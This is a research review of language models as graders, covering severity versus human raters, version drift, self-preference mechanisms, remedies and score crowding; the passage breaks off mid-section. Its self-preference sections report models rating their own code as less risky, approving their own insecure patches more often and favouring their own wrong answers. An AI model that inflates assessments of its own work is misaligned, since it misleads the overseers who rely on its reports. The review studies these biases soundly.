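Both graders rank the essays in the same order. The gap between their scores is one logit for every essay, but in points it shrinks toward the ends of the scale, where scores have less room to differ.

Researchers estimate each text's quality and each grader's severity by finding the values that make the observed scores most probable. These estimates are only relative. Adding 1 to every text's quality and 1 to every grader's severity would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the researchers have to choose where zero is. A "lenient" grader may therefore be lenient only compared with the other graders in the study.

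In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), ten language models and two certified human raters scored 120 pieces of writing by 30 American students of Chinese, on a scale of 0 to 6. Each rater's severity was measured relative to the average of all twelve, which was set to zero. On overall scores, one human was the most lenient rater, at −0.81 logits, and Gemini 2.0 was by far the strictest, at +1.25. That human gave an average of 3.9 points, and Gemini gave 2.5. The other human, at −0.20, was slightly stricter than two of the models. The models are now old, and the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, warns that the sample is too small to rank them. In *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference paper that also used the Rasch model, a language model matched a human expert's overall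 severity.

### Twelve models and 2,377 essays

The most thorough measurement so far is an audit by Sunkavalli (2026), *LLM Judges as Raters*. Sunkavalli pre-registered it, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. The audit used student essays from two public collections. One supplied 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, with essays scored from 0 to 200 on each of five competencies, for a total of 0 to 1000. The other, ASAP, supplied 1,400 English essays in four sets from a 2012 competition in automated scoring. Two trained raters had scored each ASAP essay.

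Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba scored the essays, each at least three times. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only the Portuguese ones, because the hosting service withdrew it partway through. The other models all read the same essays, so a difference between their averages can't come from one model having been given essays by better writers.

| Model | Portuguese: points above or below human scores | Portuguese: correlation with human scores | English: gap as % of the scale's range |
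|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | .49 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 | no data |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | −17.8 |
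| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | −18.4 |

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient and the strictest model were 219 points apart, and eleven of the twelve models gave lower scores than the human graders. The gap between models is more trustworthy than their distance from the human scores, which came from websites where students submit practice essays. Nobody knows how many people graded each essay or how strict they were. If they graded generously, the models are less severe than they look, but the 219-point gap would stay the same.

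The English essays have a better human standard, and all eleven models scored below it on all four sets. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, had already found ChatGPT and Llama too strict on the same collection. The gap between the most lenient and the strictest model was 15–33% of the scale's range, depending on the set, while the two trained raters' averages differed by about 1%. That comparison is a little unfair, since the extremes of eleven graders will be further apart than two graders typically would be, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'.

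Human raters don't always agree that closely. In Jiao and colleagues' study, the two certified raters' average scores differed by about 7% of the range. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), which also looked at AP Chinese writing, found that human raters varied more in average strictness than models did. The audit's ratio of 8 to 15 probably reflects how closely the two ASAP raters agreed as much as it reflects the models.

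Differences of this size affect which essays pass. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 4 out of 6 on one of the English sets and treated the second trained rater's scores as correct. Individual models wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%, while the first trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

The Rasch model fitted these data poorly. It assumes that a grader's scores for the five competencies are independent once quality and severity are known, but each grading model's five scores were correlated, a sign of a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore relied mainly on raw points, which ranked the grading models in the same order.

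### Why correlation misses severity

Each model's correlation with the human scores in the table falls between .47 and .56, but it doesn't indicate how strict the model is. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation and was the third strictest model. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had correlations of .53, but the average scores they gave were 149 points apart.

This follows from the definition of the statistic:

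r = average of (x − mean of x) × (y − mean of y) / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

If a grader takes 100 points off every essay, its mean also drops by 100, so x − mean of x stays the same for each essay. The standard deviation doesn't change either, so the correlation stays the same. Grader A in the earlier example gave all four drafts two points too many, and its scores still have a correlation of 1.0 with the trusted scores. Rank correlations aren't affected by this kind of severity either, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order.

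Quadratic weighted kappa, the usual agreement statistic in essay scoring, is sensitive to severity because it penalizes a score more the further it is from the human one. It was .38 for Llama 4 Maverick and .25 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a low kappa can also result from erratic grading, and it doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. The simplest remedy is to report the average difference from the human scores alongside the correlation.

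Another weakness of correlation is that it depends on whose scores the model has to match. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One model's scores correlated .43 to .61 with the three experts' and only .03 to .07 with the five crowdworkers'. Cong and colleagues fitted Rasch models to ratings of the same summaries and saw something similar after separating out severity. The quality estimates from 17 small open models correlated .37 with those from experts and crowdworkers together. With only the experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation was .69.

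### New versions of the same model

A measurement of one model's severity may not hold for the next version. In all five pairs of older and newer models in the audit, severity changed by more than chance would explain. On the Portuguese essays, scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. They fell by 19 points from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick, and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms, its students' scores would drop sharply even if their writing hadn't changed.

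The changes don't all go in the same direction, and they may not carry over from one task to another. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more lenient than Sonnet 4.5 on the English essays (−18.4% against −21.7%) but far stricter on the Portuguese ones. The English figures are less stable, however. When Sunkavalli reworded the grading instructions, the ranking of the models by strictness changed considerably in English but stayed nearly the same in Portuguese.

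Kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs. Sunkavalli had predicted that new versions would change severity but not kappa, so that anyone tracking only agreement would miss the change. All the models ran on Amazon's hosting service, and a change in how the service runs a model could also have shifted its scores, with the same effect for users.

Within one version, turning off the randomness in the models' output moved their average severity by at most 9 points out of 1000. Grading an essay many times and averaging therefore gives a steadier score that is still too low. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones had a larger effect, moving severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores and making some models stricter and others more lenient.

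### Studies in which models are lenient

Other studies suggest the opposite. For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi dialect and culture. Three models produced 302 answers in total, and an expert graded each one. Five models then graded the answers using the expert's criteria, but without seeing the expert's verdicts. No model graded answers from its own provider's models, so self-preference can't explain the results.

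| Grader | Average error (percentage points) | Average size of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.12 | 10.21 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.01 | 13.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.32 | 10.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.10 | 11.35 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | +6.56 | 12.42 |

Every grader except GPT-5.4 scored higher than the experts on average. The leniency is small compared with the errors on individual answers, which shows that all five also scored many answers too low.

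The rubric itself biases errors toward leniency. It gives points for merits that a correct answer should have and deducts points for faults, but it lists only the faults that the expert found in that particular answer. A model grader can raise the score by overlooking a listed fault, but it can't deduct points for an unlisted one. For one answer about Iraqi slang for banknotes, the expert awarded none of the 37 points available for five merits and deducted 26 points for six faults, for a score of −26/37, or −70%. A model grader couldn't score this answer any lower, and overlooking a single six-point fault would raise the score by 16 percentage points. By contrast, a grader that scores essays from 0 to 1000 can lower the score for any fault it finds.

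Still, models have been lenient without such a list. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on public procurement disputes. GPT-4o scored all their answers higher than the human examiners did. Its scores for style and language were close to theirs, but it largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses they found. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models graded each other's and their own assessments of the risk posed by merchants, and scored them 0.46 points higher on average than 26 payments industry experts did. This average includes self-grades, which were especially high for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, at 1.14 and 1.03 points above the experts' scores.

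### What differs between the strict and the lenient cases

Language models can be lenient with human writing as well as with model writing. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a language model graded teachers' answers more leniently than the human raters did on both tasks. Authorship alone may therefore not explain why models graded the human-written essays too strictly but were lenient with the model-written answers about Arabic, Polish law and merchants.

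In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), the same 17 open models graded students' code from two university exams. On the machine learning exam, 15 of the 17 gave too many points. On the computer vision exam, some gave too many and some too few, and none gave more than 1.68 points too many out of 35. Students wrote all the code in both cases, so the difference must come from the exams, their rubrics or the people whose marks served as the standard. Similarly, in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), two Gemini models graded Estonian ninth-grade exam essays more strictly than the human graders did, but not twelfth-grade ones.

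A grader's strictness can also depend on whether it has a reference solution. On the vision exam, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite gave 1.78 points too few when the prompt included one and 3.30 too many when it didn't. A grader that can compare an answer with a correct solution may notice departures it would otherwise miss. This is relevant to self-grading because a model checking its own answer rarely has a reference solution, but the result comes from one model on one exam.

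Instructions can have an even larger effect. Habibullah and colleagues added a preamble telling the models to grade harshly, award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit for code that doesn't run. On the vision exam, 14 of the 17 open models became badly inaccurate, and Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave an average of 0.00 points out of 35. On the machine learning exam, the same preamble made seven models more accurate because it canceled out their leniency.

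Whether models look lenient or severe can also depend on the mix of good and bad work they grade. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), models gave an average of 2.15 to essays that people scored 1, and 4.00 to essays that people scored 6. The same models would look lenient by 1.15 points in a class of the weakest writers and severe by 2 points in a class of the strongest. The audit found this scale compression on some sets of essays but not on others.

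Finally, a high score can be unfavorable. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of social media comments, where a higher rating means more hateful. All nine had lower severity than the median human rater, so they were lenient in the Rasch sense even though this meant calling comments hateful more readily. More capable models tended to be slower to call a comment hateful (r = .52 across 33 models), and reversing the order of the questions had the same effect on four of the nine.

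Model graders are therefore not consistently lenient or consistently strict. The Arabic, Polish and payments results fit a narrower claim, that models are lenient with text written by models, but those studies also differ from the essay studies in their tasks, rubrics and human graders. To test this claim, the same people and the same models would need to grade human and model answers to the same questions under one rubric.

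## Why a model scores its own output higher

A model grading its own output is in a different position from one grading another author's work. The output is often just above in the same conversation, and the prompt may say who wrote it. The wording is the kind the model tends to produce, and the grader shares any mistaken beliefs the author held. Any of these differences could raise the score, and researchers have tried to vary them one at a time.

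### Position in the conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, keeping the output the same and changing only where it appeared. In the fresh context, the output is in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the same-turn arrangement, the model writes the output and scores it in a single response. In the next-turn arrangement, the output is the model's previous message, and the user then asks for a score. Self-attribution bias is how much more favorable the scores are in these two arrangements than in the fresh context. Quality and writing style can't explain the bias, because the output is identical.

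The clearest test used SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. A model wrote a patch for each bug and scored the patch's correctness out of 10, and the project's own tests determined whether it worked. When GPT-5 scored its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Given one working patch and one broken one, GPT-5 would rank the broken one higher about 1 time in 100 in a fresh context and 11 times in 100 when it scored each patch in the response that produced it.

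AUROC fell because the scores of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. A bonus of the same size for every patch would have left it unchanged, as grader A's two extra points did. Suppose a working patch gets an 8 in a fresh context and a broken one gets a 4. If self-attribution adds one point to the first and three to the second, the scores become 9 and 7. The working patch still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk from four points to two, so ordinary variation between patches will reverse the order more often, and raising the pass mark can't fully correct this.

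To test whether the follow-up question raises scores regardless of who wrote the patch, Khullar and colleagues also put other models' patches in the grader's previous turn. Claude Sonnet 4 scored GPT-5's patches this way with an AUROC of 0.99. Across all combinations of grader and author, the inflation was largest when the two were the same model. Testing a self-grader on a stored set of other models' outputs may therefore give an AUROC of 0.99 for a grader that will reach only 0.92 on its own work.

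Making another author's work appear to be the model's own has a weak effect on scores on average, but it can shift them in either direction. In one test, ten models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, both with and without the essay appearing as their own. Seven became stricter when it appeared as their own, including Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points out of 10, while Claude 3.5 Haiku became more lenient by 0.74 points.

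Models also rated their own code and actions as less risky than when they rated the same work in a fresh context. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. A few risk ratings dropped from 9 or 10 out of 10 to 0. Ratings reversed toward leniency 5 to 10 times as often as toward severity.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating its code and found no consistent change in the bias. The bias sometimes weakened when the reasoning was longer. They suggest this happened because the transcript leaves out the reasoning, so the output looks less like something the model has just produced.

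### Choosing an answer and then scoring it

A score could also rise because the model has already committed to an answer, or just because it is scoring the same thing a second time. Khullar and colleagues designed a multiple-choice test to separate these two causes. The model first rates every option from 0 to 10, then chooses one, then rates them all again.

For example, a model might rate four options 6, 6, 4 and 3 and choose the first. If its second ratings are 7, 7, 5 and 4, every rating has risen equally and the choice made no difference. If they are 8, 6, 4 and 3, only the chosen option's rating has risen. The models did tend to raise their rating of the option they had chosen, although the effect was smaller and less consistent than for code. People similarly remember an option they chose as better than it seemed at the time, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias.

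A higher second rating can be justified, since a model may have worked out more of the problem while choosing. The researchers therefore included 1,000 invented questions with no right answer, where extra knowledge can't justify a higher rating.

The experiments leave some gaps. The conversations were short, whereas a coding agent may review its work after hundreds of steps. The bug reports were ones an older Llama model had failed to fix, so easy bugs are underrepresented. Only the code-correctness test had an outside standard, so in the other tests the fresh-context ratings could have been too harsh.

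### Telling the grader who wrote it

A prompt can also state who wrote the output. Chae and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with the same ten models and the same task of choosing 20 story constraints. For each grader, they formed 40 pairs, each with one of its own selections and one by another model. The grader had scored the two almost equally in the blind experiment, within 0.25 points on average and 1 point on each quality. It then scored each selection three times under each of two labels, "your own selection" and one that attributed it to "another language model", for a total of 4,800 gradings.

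| True author | Labeled as the grader's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points out of 7, ranging from 0.29 for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality. The true author made almost no difference, largely because the pairs were deliberately matched on the grader's own earlier scores. The more informative result is that a false label raised scores as much as a true one.

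Roughly two-thirds of the 0.43-point gap comes from models marking down work attributed to another model. Compared with the blind scores, the "your own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points on average, while the "another language model" label lowered them by about 0.28. Six models raised scores under the first label and lowered them under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the first, GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the second, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both.

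Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale of 1 to 10, the "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24 compared with the other label, but it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Khullar and colleagues appear to contradict this. They presented the same insecure patches in a fresh context and told the grader that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. Average ratings for a given model typically differed by at most half a point on a 10-point scale across these conditions, and they concluded that stating authorship does not reliably produce the bias.

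The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On a scale of 1 to 7, 0.43 is about 7% of the six-point range. Half a point out of 10 is 5%, and the 0.20 for research proposals is about 2%. Khullar's team considered a shift of up to half a point small because position in the conversation caused much larger shifts. Still, scores from all ten of Chae's graders shifted in the same direction, which needs an explanation.

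The difference in task is the most likely explanation for the conflict. Whether 20 constraints would make an original story is a matter of taste, so a grader has little besides the label to go on, whereas a grader judging an insecure patch can point to a specific flaw. The wording may matter too, since Chae's prompts contrasted "your own" with "another language model" in a task where the model had no other information about the author. Differences in how the teams matched quality probably don't explain the conflict, because each team showed graders the same item under different labels. The two teams also used different models, and nobody has run both sets of prompts on the same items.

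Older evidence also suggests that the effect of a label depends on the material. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models choose between two news summaries, then swapped the author names on them. On one collection of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own name. Swapping the names made no clear difference for them on another collection, or for Llama 2 on either.

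When texts carry real model names, reputation also influences the scores. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf and colleagues attached the names of commercial models to texts, sometimes falsely. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of who had written the text. False names shifted quality ratings by up to 12 percentage points. Under true names, Claude would therefore seem to overrate its own texts and Gemini to underrate its own, even if neither treated its own work differently. Chae's team avoided this problem by naming no model.

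### Recognizing one's own writing

Most self-grading prompts don't mention the author, so labels can't explain all self-preference. An early proposal, from 2024, was that models favor their own text because they recognize it. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own news summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognize their own summaries, which raised the models' accuracy above 90%. As a model got better at recognizing its own summaries, its preference for them increased almost linearly.

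They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, to check that training in general was not responsible. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as the others. This is consistent with recognition causing preference, but a third property could also be changing both. The researchers acknowledged that the correlation alone doesn't prove a cause.

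Another difficulty for this account is that models are much worse at recognizing their own text when they see it alone, which is how they usually assign numeric scores. When asked about single summaries, GPT-4 put only a 4% probability on having written its own, compared with 20% on having written Llama 2's.

Newer models did no better in *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025). Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, read 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words, all written by the same ten models. When asked to pick the author from a list, they were right about 10–11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, partly because they associated those families with good writing. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, they averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72%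 on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering no.

### Familiar wording

A model could favor its own text without recognizing it, if it favors any text that resembles what it would have written. The usual measure of this is *perplexity*, which shows how surprising a text is to a particular model. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens:

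perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln(probability of each token, given the tokens before it))

If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the probabilities were 1/10 and 1/40, the perplexity would be 20. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it tends to write tokens it gives a high probability.

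In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's choices between its answers and another model's. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The researchers then compared the verdicts of six other models with perplexity, which is lower for text that is more familiar to a model. Most of the six favored low-perplexity answers more than people did. For four of them, it made little difference whether the familiar answer was their own or another model's. On this account, a model favors its own answers only because they are familiar to it.

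GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of all, but nobody could check whether familiarity explained it because the model's perplexity scores were not available. Wataoka and colleagues later added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favored familiar text more than people did, but the dataset had no human verdicts on those models' own answers.

### Testing both accounts in 2026

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared models' treatment of their own and others' work at similar levels of perplexity. The graders gave yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria, such as whether a program passes a given test, and the researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed. Their measure is a ratio:

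self-preference ratio = share of failed criteria wrongly passed in the grader's own outputs / the same share in unrelated models' outputs

A grader that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5, while a generally lenient grader that wrongly passes 60% of both has a ratio of 1.

For nine open models, the researchers sorted outputs into quarters by their perplexity to the grader. They also asked each grader whether it had written each output, and split the outputs it had actually written by its answer. The reference verdicts for medical advice came from a vote of five models, and those for the other two tasks came from programs.

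| Task | Most familiar quarter of outputs | Own outputs it recognized | Own outputs it did not recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical advice | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Following simple instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio in the first column should be 1. For code it is 1.48 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), so self-preference remains even when other models' code is about as familiar as the grader's own. The evidence is weaker for the other two tasks. The effect for medical advice (1.03) is statistically reliable but tiny, and the ratio for instructions (0.94) is compatible with no self-preference. Familiarity is also matched only roughly, since outputs in the same quarter can still differ in perplexity. The less familiar quarters provide little evidence because a model's own outputs rarely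 fall there.

Recognition explains the leniency better, at least for code. Graders were more lenient toward their own failed code when they identified it as theirs than when they didn't. But the lenient judgment may come first and lead the grader to identify the code as its own. Bai's team found that models partly judge authorship by quality, so a grader that mistakes a broken program for a good one may be more likely to attribute it to itself.

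Across all twelve graders in the study, the ratio for code also rose with length, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a grader's own outputs to 5.32 for the longest. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to check. A model may be most likely to grade its own output leniently when it is hardest to tell whether the output is correct.

Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as the explanation. Each model had its own pattern of choosing story constraints, so its selections should have been familiar to it, yet the blind experiment found little or no self-preference on average. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because perplexity measures wording and every model chose from the same sentences.

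Models rarely recognize their own text when they see it in isolation, but recognition could still explain why position in the conversation matters so much. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that models can check whether the text in their previous turn matches what they had been about to write. Another model's patch, inserted in the same place, would match less well. That would fit the finding by Khullar's team that models inflate scores most for their own output, but nobody has shown that this check affects scores.

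### Agreeing with one's own conclusion

Some self-preference is unrelated to style. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models answer questions about long stories and articles and briefly explain each answer. Each model then chose between its own answer and another model's, exactly one of which was right. Models were more likely to prefer their own wrong answers when they had recognized those answers as their own in a separate prompt (r = .63).

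To disguise the author, the researchers replaced two words of a model's own explanation with synonyms. The model then recognized the explanation less often and chose it less often when it was wrong. Human raters judged the two versions equal in 500 examples, so the synonyms had not simply made the explanation worse. The same edits affected graders less when neither answer was their own.

In a further experiment, each grader paraphrased its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the grader's own style. Self-preference increased, even though the paraphrasing should have removed whatever part of it came from style. With no difference in style left, the graders chose the answer they agreed with, which was usually their own.

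An evaluator can change an output's position, labels and style because they are part of how the output is presented to the grader. But a model that misreads the story will probably keep misreading it however the prompt is changed.

### Starting a fresh context

The simplest remedy is to copy the output into a new conversation and ask for the score there. For GPT-5's patches, this raised AUROC from 0.89 or 0.92 to 0.99. It takes some extra computing because the grader must process the task and the output again.

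The benefit may be smaller for written reviews. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 programs, documents and scripts that the same model had written. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, reliably worse than the fresh-session reviews. A fresh session that also included the original instructions scored 23.8%.

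The experiment has two limitations. Song dropped one run of the original-session reviews after finding that its records might not be genuine model output. With that run included, the fresh session would have been significantly better. The errors were also planted rather than made by the model itself, so the experiment may miss the inflation that Khullar's team found for a model's own broken code.

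A fresh context also doesn't remove ordinary self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it. All eight favored their own answers, including the models whose answers the others ranked low. Differences in severity can't cause this, since every ranking uses the same eight positions. In simulated consultations with patients, the average gap was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

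### Hiding the author

Ansari and colleagues also revealed the authors' names for 200 of the questions. Self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 positions, so hiding the names had not reduced it, and a blind procedure can still be heavily biased. This doesn't contradict Chae's results, because a list of eight product names is a different cue from the words "your own".

Leaving out any mention of the author is still sensible, because it has no downside. Attributing the work to "another language model" is riskier. In Chae's experiment, that label pushed scores below the blind ones, so using it would replace a slight bias toward leniency with a larger bias toward severity.

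Disguising the style is harder to recommend for numeric self-grades. Mahbub and Feng tested it only in pairwise comparisons, and their paraphrasing experiment shows that removing more of the style difference can make the results worse. They did improve results on programming tasks by rewriting a model's code in a different style without changing its behavior. This method requires checking that each rewritten program still passes the same tests, and a self-grade is less useful when such tests are available.

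### Using another model as the grader

Only a different grader can help when the problem is a mistaken belief. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Different models then accepted or rejected each solution, and Flash-Lite revised the rejected ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Right after revision |
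|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52 |

The outside reviewer gpt-oss-20b raised the number of correct answers from 52 to 64 without making any correct answer wrong. The model reviewing itself was the most severe of the three reviewers, rejecting 35% of its own correct solutions.

Measured by AUROC, however, the outside reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, was hardly better than the self-reviewer at telling right solutions from wrong ones (0.77 against 0.75). For accept-or-reject verdicts, AUROC is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. gpt-oss-20b was more lenient, and its few rejections were more often followed by a successful correction. Part of the leniency was accidental, because Tanveer counted unreadable reviews as acceptances and 16% of gpt-oss-20b's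 were unreadable. The difference in final accuracy, 64 against 58, could also be due to chance.

Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, accepted nearly everything and changed no final answers. An outside grader has to be competent at the task, and it should come from another developer because some models favor models related to them.

Using a group of graders can reduce the effect of one model's bias. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five models from different families. For code, the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs fell from 1.78 when it graded itself to 1.29 under the vote, and GPT-5's fell from 20.15 to 4.18. GPT-5's ratio remained large partly because models share mistakes. On criteria that every model's output had failed, the five graders agreed more often than chance about which ones to mark as passed.

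An outside grader can also be stricter or more lenient overall than the self-grader, and this difference can be larger than the self-preference that switching graders removes. Anyone who changes graders therefore has to set the pass mark again.

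## Scores that crowd into a few values

Changing the pass mark can't separate two drafts with the same score, which was the problem with graders B and C. Language models often have the same problem because their scores crowd near the top of the scale, stay away from its ends, or fall on only two or three values. Most of the evidence concerns models grading other authors' work. The exception is research on the confidence ratings models give their own answers, a form of self-grading.

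### Where the scores gather

Crowding near the top is the best documented pattern. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve models score pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts. GPT-4 had preferred one response in each pair. The models scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 10, without a reference answer. The preferred responses nearly always scored high, often above 8, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained for grading, gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. The problem is the small gap, since the high scores themselves may be fair if the rejected responses were still good. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look strong to a grader that sees nothing else.

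Some models' scores crowd much less than others'. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 models and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models used a 1-to-10 scale to score the same attempted solutions to research-level mathematics problems. The Qwen3 scores clustered near 10, especially those from the larger model, while the gpt-oss scores covered much of the scale. Because the solutions were the same, their quality can't explain the difference.

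GPT-5's scores tended to crowd toward the middle when it graded a medical test in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and other models score 597 drawings, about 100 for each human score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5.

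Zhang and colleagues call this central tendency, but the scores the models overused were 1 and 4, not the 2 and 3 around the midpoint. This pattern is milder than the error of grader C, who gave only scores in the middle of the scale. It may also do little harm in practice, because the study's screening rule counts a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so moving a drawing from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 4 doesn't change the result.

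Zhang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored drawings, five for each score, raised its accuracy on the 5s from 22% to 52%, but on the 0s only from 35% to 41%. They suspected that medical language was making the model cautious, but when they removed it, accuracy on the 5s fell to 5%.

In the last pattern, a model uses only two or three values. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), 26 models and three qualified examiners graded 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam on a scale of 0 to 10 with half points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nine answers a 3.5 and the other six a 7.5. On a set of 150 answers, the only other scores it gave were a few 1.5s and 5.5s.

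Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe this as sorting answers into pass and fail. The rubric may be part of the cause. The grader has to choose a tier and then a score within that tier's range. The ranges include 1–2, 2–5, 5–6 and 7–8, and their midpoints (1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5) are the four values that Haiku used. The model may have chosen a tier each time and then defaulted to its midpoint.

The usual statistics, the mean and standard deviation, would not reveal this crowding. Haiku's mean was 5.1, close to the middle of the scale. Its standard deviation was 2.0, larger than the 1.5 of two of the three human examiners, because its two values are four points apart. Counting ties detects both scores that lie close together and scores that pile up on two distant values, while the standard deviation detects only the first kind.

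### How often scores tie

If a grader's scores for two outputs are independent, the chance that they tie is the sum of the squared shares of each score:

chance of a tie = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

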